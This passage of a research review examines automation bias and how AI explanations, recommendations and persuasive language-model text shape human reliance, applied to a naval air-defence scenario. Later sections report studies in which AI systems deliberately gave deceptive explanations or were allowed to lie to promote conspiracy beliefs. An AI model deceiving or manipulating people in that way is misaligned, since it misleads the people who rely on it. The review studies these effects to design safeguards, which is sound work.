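*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) shows more clearly how often people go wrong with a misleading aid. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. They had to press the correct button when a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft symbol passed a waypoint. Half of them had a computer that announced these events and gave instructions for responding. The experimenters told this group that the computer could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right.

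The computer was right about 88 of the 100 events, missed six and gave a wrong directive on another six. The table below is calculated from the average scores Skitka gave in *Automation*, a report for NASA.

| Type of event | Number | Correct with the computer | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer right | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Computer silent | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Computer wrong | 6 | 2.1 | about 6 |
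| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the computer made omission errors on 41 percent of the events on which it was silent, against 3 percent for students without it. Those with the computer also made commission errors on 65 percent of its wrong directives. They still did better overall, because the computer helped them on ordinary events, which were much more numerous.

That balance depends on how often the computer fails. It added about 0.13 correct responses per ordinary event and reduced them by about 0.52 per failure. Assuming that students behaved in the same way, it would have done more harm than good if it had failed on more than about a fifth of events. This calculation also counts all errors as equally bad. In air defence, shooting down one airliner could outweigh many correct identifications, so an improvement in average accuracy would be a poor reason to accept an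 aid.

The computer both gave the students information and told them what to do, so this experiment does not separate the effects of the two roles. However, omission errors can occur without a recommendation. The students missed events because they had come to rely on the computer to notice them, and a crew could come to rely on a language model's summary in the same way.

Even the commission errors cannot be attributed entirely to recommendations. In a follow-up experiment with the same task, Skitka illustrated a wrong directive with a false statement of fact, that a gauge was in the red zone when it was not. Each gauge had its own button, so anyone who believed the statement knew which button to press without being told. "The aircraft is hostile" can work in the same way on a ship where standing orders specify how the crew should treat hostile aircraft.

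Professional pilots showed the same pattern in a simulator with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000), virtually all of them shut down an engine after a false fire message, although the experimenters had reminded them before the flight that five other indicators of fire were available. Yet the pilots said afterwards that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

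The students followed the computer even though they underestimated its accuracy. On average they thought it was right about 82 percent of the time, when the true figure was 94 percent. So telling a crew that a model makes mistakes may do little by itself.

The follow-up experiment tested several remedies on 144 students, some working alone and some in pairs. Students who learned about omission and commission errors in training followed an average of 2.6 of the six wrong directives, compared with 3.8 after the usual training. Neither ordering students to verify every directive, printing "Verify" beside each one, nor adding a second crew member made a reliable difference. None of the measures reduced omission errors. These results weaken the case for a navy trying to make explanations safe by ordering crews to check them, because an explanation-only model can still leave out a cue.

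### The same information with and without advice

Most comparisons of the two roles change several things at once, because an aid that recommends usually also presents different information. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025) held the information constant. In the experiment, 142 students chose the better of two uninhabited vehicles for each of 120 missions. The choice depended on travel time, fuel and how easily others could detect the vehicle, with different weights for each mission. Conditions along the route, such as traffic, altered the scores.

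One group saw only the map and the basic figures. A second also saw graphs of the scores the software had calculated, and a third saw how it had calculated them. Every student completed half the missions with a recommendation and half without. The software recommended the right vehicle on 82.5 percent of missions. Its wrong recommendations came from mistakes in the calculations shown in the graphs.

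With recommendations, students chose correctly 89 percent of the time, compared with 85 percent without, and made correct decisions about a second faster. They were slightly worse at judging whether the software's information was accurate, at 93 percent compared with 94. Defenders of an explanation-only role would predict this effect, since people without advice looked harder at the information, but the difference is only one percentage point.

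The results without recommendations are more troubling for the explanation role. Students who saw the graphs took longer and reported a higher workload than students who did not, but were no more accurate. The graphs improved accuracy only when a recommendation came with them. A navy that kept the explanations but removed the recommendations might therefore slow its crews without improving their decisions.

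The experiment is a limited test of safety. Its accuracy figures average over all missions, most of which had a correct recommendation, so they do not show how much harm wrong advice did. After each mission, students who had the graphs also had to say whether the software's information was accurate, and they then learned whether they were right. Both the question and the feedback encouraged them to check the information. By contrast, a crew that explains away a missing IFF reply may not learn of its mistake for months, if ever.

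*Beyond Recommendations* (2024) compared two kinds of support in a study of 32 professional pilots deciding where to divert a flight. One recommends an airport first, and the pilot then works backwards to judge whether it is a good choice. The other, called continuous support, helps the pilot consider the facts and the surrounding airports while working towards a decision. This helped pilots reason forwards and think beyond what the system offered. They decided faster when continuous support was combined with recommendations.

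Both experiments give developers a measurable reason to add advice to a system that at first only presented information. With advice, the students were faster and more accurate, and the pilots were faster. A trial that scores a military system on average performance would create the same pressure to expand its role, even if the rare cases in which advice misleads matter most.

### Fixed displays and written explanations

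In the experiments on icing and uninhabited vehicles, designers had decided beforehand what the information aid would show and where, which made some errors visible. When the software in Gegoff and colleagues' most detailed display failed to account for a condition on the route, the condition's symbol was missing from the graph but still on the map. A student could find the mistake by comparing the two.

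Prose has no fixed place for each cue, so nothing on the screen shows when the model has left one out. The model's wording also connects the cues it includes. For example, "The aircraft has not replied and is descending towards the ship" suggests a single hostile purpose, whereas a panel with separate entries for IFF and altitude leaves the crew to make that connection.

The reliability figures are also hard to apply to explanations. Rovira and colleagues could set an aid to be right 80 percent of the time because each output was either right or wrong. The two accounts of the approaching aircraft would both score 100 percent on a fact check, and the explanation a crew receives also depends on what they ask.

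On the other hand, a crew can ask a language model for evidence against its first explanation, which they cannot do with a fixed display. If they ask why the aircraft might be an airliner, a good answer could include the cue that the first explanation left out. Experiments with gauges and status panels cannot show whether crews would ask under time pressure or whether the model would answer well.

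The finding that wrong information does less harm than wrong advice is therefore most relevant to a model whose output resembles a status display, with a stable set of cues and the raw values beside them, and least relevant to one that writes a persuasive account concluding that a track is "hostile". A direct test would give trained crews the same track with a fixed display, a written explanation or a recommendation, build the same mistake into all three, and record how often crews using each format fire on an airliner.

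## Experiments on how explanations change reliance

An explanation of a machine's output can help people notice errors in it, or it can lead them to accept more of the output whether or not it is right. Average accuracy does not distinguish these effects, because someone who accepts everything from a machine that is usually right will also score well. The most useful experiments therefore report separately how people did when the machine was wrong.

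*The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance*, by Mary Dzindolet and colleagues (2003), reports an early series of experiments using a military task. Students viewed slides of terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army post in Oklahoma, and said whether each contained a camouflaged soldier. An automated aid also gave its answer. The students trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make mistakes they distrusted it even when it was reliable. Some students also learned that the aid might err because shadows and other natural shapes can resemble a person. These students trusted the aid more and relied on it more, even when its performance did not justify this.

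The explanation was about the aid in general, so it could not show students which answers were wrong, but it gave them a reason to excuse the aid's mistakes. That is useful when people ignore good aids, as they often do. But a navy that explains to its crews why a language model sometimes gets things wrong should not assume that this will make them more careful. The training that reduced commission errors for Skitka and colleagues covered people's mistakes rather than the computer's.

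### Explanations of individual answers

Most research since then has looked at explanations of single outputs. Many studies reported that such explanations improved decisions, but Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noted in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI in those studies was usually much more accurate than the people. In one test on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51 percent of the time, the AI 87 percent, and the two together 75 percent. Anything that made people defer to the AI would have raised their score, whether or not they understood the explanation.

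Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks at which people and the AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 online workers, who either judged whether beer or book reviews were positive or answered logic questions from the US law school admission test. The AI was correct on 84 percent of the reviews and 65 percent of the logic questions. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and confidence. Some also saw an explanation, which highlighted words in the reviews or gave a short written argument for the answer to a logic question.

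On the beer reviews, people working alone scored 82 percent and people who saw the AI's answer and confidence scored 89 percent, which was also better than the AI alone. People who saw an explanation as well scored 88 percent, which was not significantly different from 89. On both the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so their average accuracy stayed about the same. On the book reviews, however, people did about 5 percent better on the AI's mistakes when they had an explanation. Most people could spot those mistakes unaided, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that they learned to discount the AI.

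For a safety case, the opposite effects of explanations when the AI is right and when it is wrong matter more than the average effect. If an AI is right 84 percent of the time, a gain of one percentage point in users' accuracy on the cases it gets right cancels a loss of 0.84 ÷ 0.16 = 5.25 points on the cases it gets wrong. An explanation could therefore make a crew considerably worse at catching a mistaken identification without changing their overall accuracy.

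Explanations written by a person worked no better than the software's own on the reviews. In a pilot with the beer reviews, highlighting words that supported each possible answer made participants less likely to accept a wrong one. In the main experiments, however, this made no significant difference to accuracy, and fewer participants found these explanations useful.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments and found that people working with an AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. According to MIT Sloan, where Malone teaches, combinations did best where people alone outperformed the AI and in tasks that involved creating content. An earlier meta-analysis of explanation studies found that people performed no better with explained predictions than with predictions alone. These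 averages cover many kinds of AI help, so they don't show whether a model that only explains is safer than one that recommends, but they make it unwise to assume that adding an explanation will improve a crew's decisions.

### The cost of checking

People sometimes use explanations to catch errors. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) report five studies with a total of 731 participants. Participants had to find which of four possible exits from a maze was the true one. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80 percent of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's path to that exit highlighted, and the path went through a wall when the suggestion was wrong.

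The highlighted path reduced overreliance in large mazes of 50 by 50 squares but made no notable difference in small and medium ones. Solving a large maze is hard, but checking whether a highlighted path crosses a wall is much easier. When the explanation listed the same path in words ("left, up, right" and so on), people accepted wrong suggestions about as often as they did with no explanation. In another version, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong suggestion. In a separate study, people caught more errors when a correct answer earned 50 cents than when it earned one cent.

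Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. A simple formula captures the idea. Checking is worthwhile if

*p* × *q* × *L* > *c*,

where *p* is how likely the person thinks it is that the output is wrong, *q* is the chance that a check would expose the error, *L* is the loss from accepting a wrong output, and *c* is the cost of checking. The table uses invented numbers, with *L* set at 100.

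| Explanation | *p* | *q* | Benefit of checking | Cost of checking | Worth checking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0.9 | 18 | 30 | No |
| Easy to check | 0.2 | 0.9 | 18 | 5 | Yes |
| Hard to check | 0.2 | 0.9 | 18 | 30 | No |
| Easy to check, but reassuring | 0.04 | 0.9 | 3.6 | 5 | No |
| Easy to check, but leaves out the vital cue | 0.2 | 0.05 | 1 | 5 | No |

This explains much of the difference between the experiments' results. The highlighted path in a large maze made the AI's answer easier to check, while the written directions did not. Checking the highlighted words in a beer review means reading the review, which is the whole task, so Bansal and colleagues' explanations saved little effort. Their participants may also have become more confident in the AI, as Dzindolet's students did, which would lower *p*. Vasconcelos and colleagues tried to exclude that effect by not naming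 the AI, not stating its accuracy, and not telling people during the main trials whether their answers were right. A navy could not easily remove everything that builds trust from its system, and a language model's fluent text may itself be persuasive.

The last row of the table is the most worrying for an explanation-only role. A path through a maze is complete, so anyone who follows it to the end without meeting a wall knows that the exit is right. An account of an aircraft can be accurate and still leave out something important. A crew could confirm in seconds that the aircraft is descending and has not replied to IFF, and still not learn that airliners on the same route failed to reply last week. Quick checks that expose false statements rarely expose such omissions. Designers also could not easily copy the path that turned blue, because the researchers already knew where each wrong path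 crossed a wall, and software that could identify its own mistakes that reliably could usually avoid them.

The formula also suggests that crews should check more than online workers do, because the loss from shooting down an airliner is enormous. However high the stakes, though, a crew with four minutes cannot complete a five-minute check. High stakes also don't guarantee that people will check when they have time, since nearly all the airline pilots in the simulator shut down an engine after a false fire message.

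### Evidence beside the explanation

Giving people access to the underlying evidence is one way to make omissions easier to catch. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 208 online participants, who each assessed eight claims of the kind that professional fact-checkers investigate. A language model judged each claim true or false and gave its certainty as a percentage. Half of its verdicts were wrong. Participants could open the two short documents behind each verdict and had five minutes per claim to choose between using the verdict and doing more research.

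One group saw only the model's verdict and certainty. Another also read the model's reasons for its verdict, and a third read an explanation of what raised or lowered the model's certainty.

| What participants saw | Used correct verdicts | Used wrong verdicts | Opened all the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict and certainty only | 73% | 36% | 83% |
| Also reasons for the verdict | 76% | 39% | 57% |
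| Also reasons for the uncertainty | 71% | 32% | 55% |

The differences in how often the groups used the verdicts were small enough to be chance, so they don't show that the explanations increased or reduced overreliance. But people who had a written explanation were much less likely to open all the evidence, which suggests that some treated the explanation as a substitute for it.

Even so, people looked at the evidence far more than in earlier studies, where AI answers linked to outside pages and only 10 to 28 percent of people clicked the links. In this study, only three participants never opened a document. This fits the idea that people check more when checking takes less effort, because the documents were on the same screen. But the comparison is loose, because the tasks differed and this study told people to judge whether they could rely on the AI.

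*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), a doctoral thesis that includes this experiment, reproduces the materials. For the claim that all tea bags contain harmful microplastics, the model's verdict was "true", with 73 percent certainty. One of the two documents contained the words "but not all tea bags", so anyone who read that far could tell that the claim was false. A crew might catch an error in the same way if the missing cue is on the screen next to the explanation, but can't expect to if the cue is in last week's log.

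Three features of the experiment limit what a navy can learn from it. Half the verdicts were wrong, so participants had more reason to be suspicious than a crew using a model that rarely fails. They could also choose to do more research, whereas a commander with four minutes must act or accept the consequences of waiting. Finally, they were instructed to assume that the documents were reasonably reliable. Many complained that they could not see where the documents came from, and some took statistics as a sign of a good source. Readers of an intelligence report could likewise trust it too much because it contains precise figures.

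### Explanation without a recommendation

All the participants in these studies saw a machine's answer, with or without an explanation. A model in an explanation-only role would not give the answer, and Gajos and Mamykina (2022) tested the effect of leaving it out in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* Participants looked at pictures and descriptions of two meals and decided which contained more of a nutrient, such as fat. Each nutrition fact came up in three questions. The first measured what people already knew, the second came with help from a simulated AI, and the third measured what they had learned.

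The researchers scored improvement as a share of what was possible, so someone who went from 60 to 76 percent correct scored 0.4, having gained 16 of the 40 points available. In their first experiment, 251 people saw both a recommendation and an explanation. They scored 0.34 on questions with this help and about 0.16 on questions without it. But they learned no more from the help than from questions where they were told only whether their answer was right.

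In the third experiment, 221 people saw only an explanation, such as "Avocados are a significant source of fat", and had to work out what it implied. Their answers improved by 0.42 with the help, compared with about 0.15 without it. This time they also learned, later scoring 0.34 above where they started, compared with 0.14 when they had been told only whether they were right. A replication with new participants gave the same pattern.

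This is good evidence that people think harder about an explanation when nobody has told them the answer. It also partly addresses Bainbridge's worry that operators who follow a computer's advice get no practice in thinking, because crews who had to draw their own conclusions from a model's explanations might keep more of their skill. However, people who enjoy demanding mental work learned considerably more from the explanations than people who do not.

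The experiment provides no evidence about whether people catch errors, because the simulated AI was always correct. It also shows that an AI can withhold its recommendation and still reveal the answer. If one meal contains avocado and the question is which has more fat, the explanation identifies the answer to anyone who looks at the pictures. People had to take one short step themselves, which was enough to make them learn, but the AI's choice of fact determined the conclusion they would reach. If it had chosen a misleading fact, the same careful thinking might have led them to the wrong answer.

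### Evidence for and against each hypothesis

A model could instead give evidence on every side. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) compares two imaginary friends. Bluster always says what you should do and defends it. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you the evidence for and against it, then does the same for any alternative you raise. Miller wants decision support to work like Prudence and calls this approach evaluative AI. When he described the two friends during a talk, only three of more than 100 people in the audience preferred Bluster.

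Miller's case is based on research showing that experts quickly form one or more hypotheses and then look for evidence. Good experts look for evidence against a hypothesis as well as for it. The crews in Liebhaber and Feher's research formed hypotheses quickly but tended to explain away conflicting data. A tool that responded to "it looks like an attacker" with reasons to think otherwise would help counter that tendency.

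Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built such a tool around the weight of evidence, a measure of how strongly a piece of data *x* supports a hypothesis *h*:

woe(*h* | *x*) = log [P(*x* | *h*) ÷ P(*x* | not *h*)]

A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative weight counts against it. On the ship, the sensor evidence was three times as likely if the aircraft was hostile as if it was not. Suppose the missing IFF reply accounts for a factor of 2, and the course and descent together for a factor of 1.5. Their weights are the natural logarithms of these factors, 0.69 and 0.41, which add up to 1.10, the logarithm of 3. If the crew then learn that airliners on this route fail to reply as often as attackers would, the weight of the missing reply drops to zero and only the factor of 1.5 remains. A display with a separate weight for each cue shows what has changed.

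Adding weights in this way assumes, as Le and colleagues' model does, that the cues are independent once the hypothesis is fixed. For an aircraft that would often be wrong, because a pilot who turns towards a ship will probably also leave the air route. A display that counted both cues in full would exaggerate the threat.

In their two experiments, members of the public judged whether houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. One group saw the software's prediction and the evidence behind it. A second saw only the evidence behind the prediction. The third saw the evidence for and against all three prices, without a prediction. Comparing the second and third groups comes close to a direct comparison between a one-sided explanation and a balanced one, since neither group saw a recommendation.

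The group with evidence on all three prices made better decisions than the other two groups. They accepted the software's mistakes less often than people who saw its prediction, although they also rejected slightly more of its correct predictions. Withholding a recommendation was therefore not enough by itself, and people did better when they could also see the evidence for the answers the software had not chosen. For the approaching aircraft, this favours showing a crew both true explanations over showing either one alone.

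Predicting house prices is very different from air defence, and the participants were not experts. The balanced display also contained a hidden recommendation. The software added up the weights for each price and predicted the one with the highest total, so anyone could find its prediction by doing the same. A crew in a hurry might glance at which side has more evidence and treat that as the verdict.

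Later work has mostly extended the idea rather than tested it under pressure. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) applies the same weights to images and demonstrates them on skin cancer diagnosis. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, warns that evaluative AI takes more mental effort and that people may prefer a simple recommendation. If so, the show of hands for Prudence may be a poor guide to what people choose when they are tired or busy.

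### Committing to a view first

Another approach keeps the machine's recommendation but makes people think before they use it. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested several such steps, known as cognitive forcing. Some participants had to decide for themselves before they saw the AI's answer, and could then revise their decision. Others had to wait 30 seconds for the AI's answer or ask to see it. These steps reduced overreliance compared with simply explaining the AI's recommendations, but did not eliminate it.

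These designs also led people to follow fewer of the AI's correct recommendations, so their overall accuracy did not change significantly. People performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least. As with explanation alone, the benefit went mainly to people who enjoy effortful thinking. A navy can order its crews to use a system they dislike, but crews under pressure tend to work around a step that seems to slow them down for no benefit.

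Committing first can also lead people to disregard the machine. In a 1999 experiment by Moes and colleagues, an automated aid gave its answer only after students had given theirs, and 67 percent of the students chose to ignore it. Le and colleagues review research showing that radiologists who judge an X-ray before seeing an AI's opinion are less inclined to use that opinion, even when the AI is more accurate. Deciding first also does not guarantee that people think about what they then read. In Gajos and Mamykina's second experiment, 268 people answered before seeing the AI's recommendation and explanation. Their answers improved, but they learned no more than people who had no explanation.

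### What fits into four minutes

Some of these designs need more time than a ship's crew would have. Miller recommends evaluative AI for infrequent decisions where people have time to explore their options. Those conditions fit an officer planning a patrol better than one watching an aircraft approach at seven nautical miles a minute. A compulsory 30-second wait would use an eighth of the four minutes, and the aircraft would fly another 3.5 nautical miles in that time.

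It is uncertain whether a crew would have time to read the source documents. Warren and colleagues' participants took just under 30 minutes on average for eight claims, the instructions and a questionnaire, so each claim took less than four minutes. But they handled one claim at a time and had nothing else to do, while a crew also has to talk on the radio and watch other tracks. If three aircraft approach together, the crew has only 80 seconds for each. It is better to read the documents behind an intelligence warning before the patrol, when someone can ask where they came from.

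Short explanations take little time to read. Gajos and Mamykina's participants typically finished 24 questions in six minutes, about 15 seconds each, because each explanation was a single sentence about one fact. A balanced display like the one Liebhaber and Feher proposed for the Navy could be nearly as quick to read, and if each cue had a fixed place, the crew could see when one was missing. A language model could still add a sentence about an unusual fact, such as the airliners' failure to reply, but a crew should not have to search its prose for the basic evidence.

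Instead of waiting, an officer could commit to an estimate by recording it with one keypress before opening the model's explanation. This would also guard against double counting.

Air defence crews already tend to stick with their first hypothesis, so asking an officer to enter "hostile" before seeing the explanation could entrench a mistake that the explanation was meant to correct. A percentage is easier to revise than a label, and once the officer enters one, the system should first show the evidence that points the other way.

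## Experiments on readers of language-model text

Unlike a fixed display, a language model writes new text for each case, and that text reads smoothly whether or not it is correct. It can be any length, the reader can ask follow-up questions, and the model rather than a designer determines what to leave out.

### Explanations that convince when they are wrong

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) ran an early experiment on such text. They paid 80 online workers to judge 20 claims each as true or false. Other people had written the claims to fool readers. Each worker judged the claims under one of five conditions. Some saw only the claim, some saw it with ten Wikipedia passages, and some saw it with a paragraph in which ChatGPT gave a verdict and its reasons. ChatGPT worked from the same passages and reached the right verdict on 78 percent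 of the claims.

Workers with no help were right 59 percent of the time, those with the passages 73 percent, and those with the explanation 74 percent. Workers took one minute per claim with the explanation and two and a half minutes with the passages. The scores were very different when the claims that ChatGPT got wrong were counted separately.

| What people saw | Correct when ChatGPT's explanation was right | Correct when it was wrong |
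|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Explanation and passages | 87% | 43% |
| One case for the claim and one against | 73% | 56% |

People who read a wrong explanation did worse than people with no help, and worse than chance. They spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, so they don't seem to have noticed anything that made them slow down.

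On these figures, a better model could raise readers' average accuracy without removing the danger. If the model is right about a share *a* of claims, readers of the explanation score 0.87*a* + 0.35(1 − *a*) and readers of the passages score 0.79*a* + 0.54(1 − *a*). These scores are equal when *a* is about 0.70. If the model were right 95 percent of the time and people read its explanations in the same way, readers of the explanation would score 84 percent and readers of the passages 78 percent. But on the remaining 5 percent of claims, which in air defence might include the airliner, readers of the explanation would still be 19 percentage points less likely to be right.

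The last row of the table comes closest to an explanation-only role. ChatGPT wrote one paragraph arguing that the claim was true and another arguing that it was false, without choosing between them. Compared with a single explanation, this helped people when that explanation had been wrong and hurt them when it had been right. In Le and colleagues' house-price experiments, balanced evidence improved decisions, but their software calculated that evidence from data. A language model asked to argue for something false may invent support. For example, one false claim ranked the baseball manager Joe Torre third in career wins, and ChatGPT's supporting paragraph repeated this, although he was fifth. Workers mostly chose whichever side seemed more convincing. If a crew asked for the case that an aircraft is hostile and the case that it is an airliner, both would need to come from recorded data,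 because otherwise the crew might judge the writing rather than the evidence.

Only 16 readers received each kind of help, so the large differences in the table are more reliable than the small ones. The gain from putting passages beside a wrong explanation, from 35 to 43 percent, could be due to chance.

### Length and confidence

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) found that longer explanations mainly made people more confident in a model's answers, even though they gave readers more to check for errors. The 301 participants read a model's answers to exam and trivia questions and estimated how likely each answer was to be correct.

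The researchers measured how well people told right answers from wrong ones by how often a randomly chosen right answer had received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.6. The models' internal probabilities, which the participants could not see, scored between 0.75 and 0.78 on the same test. These probabilities therefore contained useful information about the models' reliability that was missing from the explanations.

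In a second set of experiments, readers saw answers with no explanation, a short one of around 30 words, or a long one of roughly 60 to 120 words. Their confidence in the answers rose with each increase in length, but they became no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, scoring 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none.

Wording that expressed doubt had a more useful effect. People thought an answer less likely to be correct when it began "I am not sure" than when it began "I am sure". When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal probability, they found that people judged the answers better. But people did not answer the exam questions any more accurately, because they knew too little to replace an answer they doubted. A ship's crew may be better placed, since an officer who doubts an explanation can look at the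 track or make another radio call.

Researchers from the US Army's research laboratory and two universities tested the effect of persuasive wording. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, had 320 online participants predict whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned above a certain income. Everyone saw a model's prediction and a table of facts about the person. Some also read an explanation that the researchers had asked the model to write in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

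No style of explanation made a significant difference to accuracy, but the explanations led people to follow the model's predictions more often, whether they were right or wrong. The effect was small, with the type of explanation accounting for about 3 percent of the variation in how often people followed the predictions. But these participants could see the facts and learned after every case whether they had been right, which should have helped them discount bad explanations. Further analysis suggested that the more persuasive texts may have slowed people down and made it harder for them to tell good predictions from bad ones.

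### Source links and visible contradictions

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested two features of text that might make readers more cautious. They gave 308 people eight factual questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. A fictional AI called Theta answered half of the questions incorrectly. Some answers came with an explanation, some with three links to sources, some with both and some with neither. Participants could write a follow-up question or say that they were satisfied.

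| What came with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Had a follow-up question about wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% | 65% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% | 28% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% | 47% |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% | 26% |

People agreed with wrong answers so often because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. Source links raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, which is what a navy would want. But adding an explanation to the links undid most of the drop in agreement with wrong answers.

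An explanation cut the share of people who had a question about a wrong answer by more than half (last column). Participants also rated the explanations of right and wrong answers as equally good justifications, at about 5.5 out of 7. These results weaken the hope that a crew will ask the model for evidence against its first account, because readers have little reason to ask what is missing from an explanation that seems complete.

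Contradictions did make people suspicious. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with wrong answers 70 percent of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83 percent of the time when it was consistent. Kim and colleagues suggest using software to highlight contradictions. On the ship, such software could catch an explanation that describes an aircraft as "descending" but gives a rising altitude. It would not flag either of the two true accounts of the approaching aircraft, since each is consistent.

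Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) found in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* that deliberately misleading feedback changed people's beliefs more when it included an explanation. They had 1,192 people rate statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), then revise their ratings after feedback from an AI. When the AI only labelled a false headline "true", belief in it rose by 0.71 points, and an explanation added another 0.32. For true headlines that the AI called false, the label lowered belief by 1.72 points and the explanation by another 0.72.

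The deceptive explanations also changed people's beliefs more than honest ones, though part of the difference may be because people who already lean towards the truth have less room to move closer to it. Explanations that did not logically support their verdict were less effective at making people believe false headlines. The experiment also used trivia, but one of the paper's sample items treats an aircraft's "black box" as black and labels the correct explanation, that it is orange, as deceptive. The results for headlines are therefore safer to rely on.

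Danry and colleagues asked the model to justify falsehoods and kept its best attempts. A navy's supplier would presumably do neither. The result is still relevant to unintentional mistakes, because a model that has misidentified an aircraft will also write reasons that fit the mistake.

### What makes a conversation persuasive

Most research on persuasion by language models concerns politics, where researchers tell the model which side to argue. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments, with 76,977 British adults and 19 models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale before and after talking to a model. A 200-word message from a model moved opinion by about seven points and a conversation by about ten. A month later, more than a third of the conversation's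 effect remained.

The researchers also compared eight persuasion strategies, including storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values. Telling the model to focus on facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the only instruction was to be as persuasive as possible. Across the strategies, each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Tailoring the conversation to information about the person added less than one point.

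A rule that allows explanations and forbids recommendations removes phrases like "you should", but it leaves the large supply of facts that best predicted persuasion and that an explaining model is meant to provide. Checking those facts would not remove the influence either. The most persuasive settings produced more false claims, and one model's share of accurate claims fell from 78 to 62 percent when it had to focus on information. But when the researchers told another model to make things up, it became no more persuasive, so the false claims seem to have been a by-product of saying more.

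*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tests how persuasive a model is when it has to write less. The models beat champion debaters by 4.6 points. The debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and took a minute and a half, while the models wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited a model to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it, and it moved opinion 4.2 points less than an unrestricted model.

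A word limit is therefore a plausible safeguard for a navy, although the experiment limited length and speed together and cannot separate their effects. A limit would reduce the model's influence but not eliminate it, because the restricted model still shifted opinion by nearly ten points. It would also force the model to leave out more. In 50 words, the model may be able to mention the missing IFF reply or the two airliners that failed to reply last week, but not every cue on both sides.

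A crew also cannot assume that they would notice a model misleading them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model, which was told to argue for or against the theory and allowed to lie. The model could substantially raise or lower belief, and people rated it as more informative and collaborative when it promoted the conspiracy. A later correction reversed the effect. This is encouraging for a planning staff with days to spare, but a correction would come too late for a crew that had already launched a missile.

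These effect sizes cannot be applied to an explanation-only role, because the models were arguing for a side, political opinions cannot be checked against an instrument reading, and the conversations typically lasted 9 to 14 minutes. In that role, adding facts that all support the same conclusion plausibly still makes a text more persuasive, even if nobody intended to persuade.

### Summaries and help with writing

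Language models can change the tone of a text when they summarise it, even though summarising looks like the safest job to give them because it doesn't require answering a question or making an argument. Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, had four small or older models summarise news interviews and product reviews, then used another model to classify each original and summary as positive, negative or neutral. The summary's classification differed from the original's in about 22 percent of cases. For news interviews, the most common change was from negative to neutral, followed by neutral to negative. About 6 percent of summaries drew noticeably more on the beginning of a text than on its middle.

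Those percentages describe the summaries, not their readers. The inference that the summaries would change readers' decisions rests on research into framing, including experiments cited by Alessa and colleagues in which altered headlines affected how groups decided. Tone is also a crude measure of framing. A summary of an intelligence warning could keep the alarming tone but omit the statement that the source is unreliable, and it would still pass a sentiment test.

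Experiments with writing assistants provide more direct evidence that a language model can influence people without making a recommendation. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences, which the researchers had set to favour one side. These people's posts and their answers to a later attitude survey leaned towards the assistant's side. Most did not notice that the assistant was biased.

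The assistant only suggested wording, but people who accepted its suggestions, or merely read them, ended up with somewhat different views. A navy might well class such a tool as clerical help. But if an intelligence officer uses it to draft the morning's threat warning, the model's slant could reach the commander under the officer's name, and perhaps with the officer's sincere agreement.

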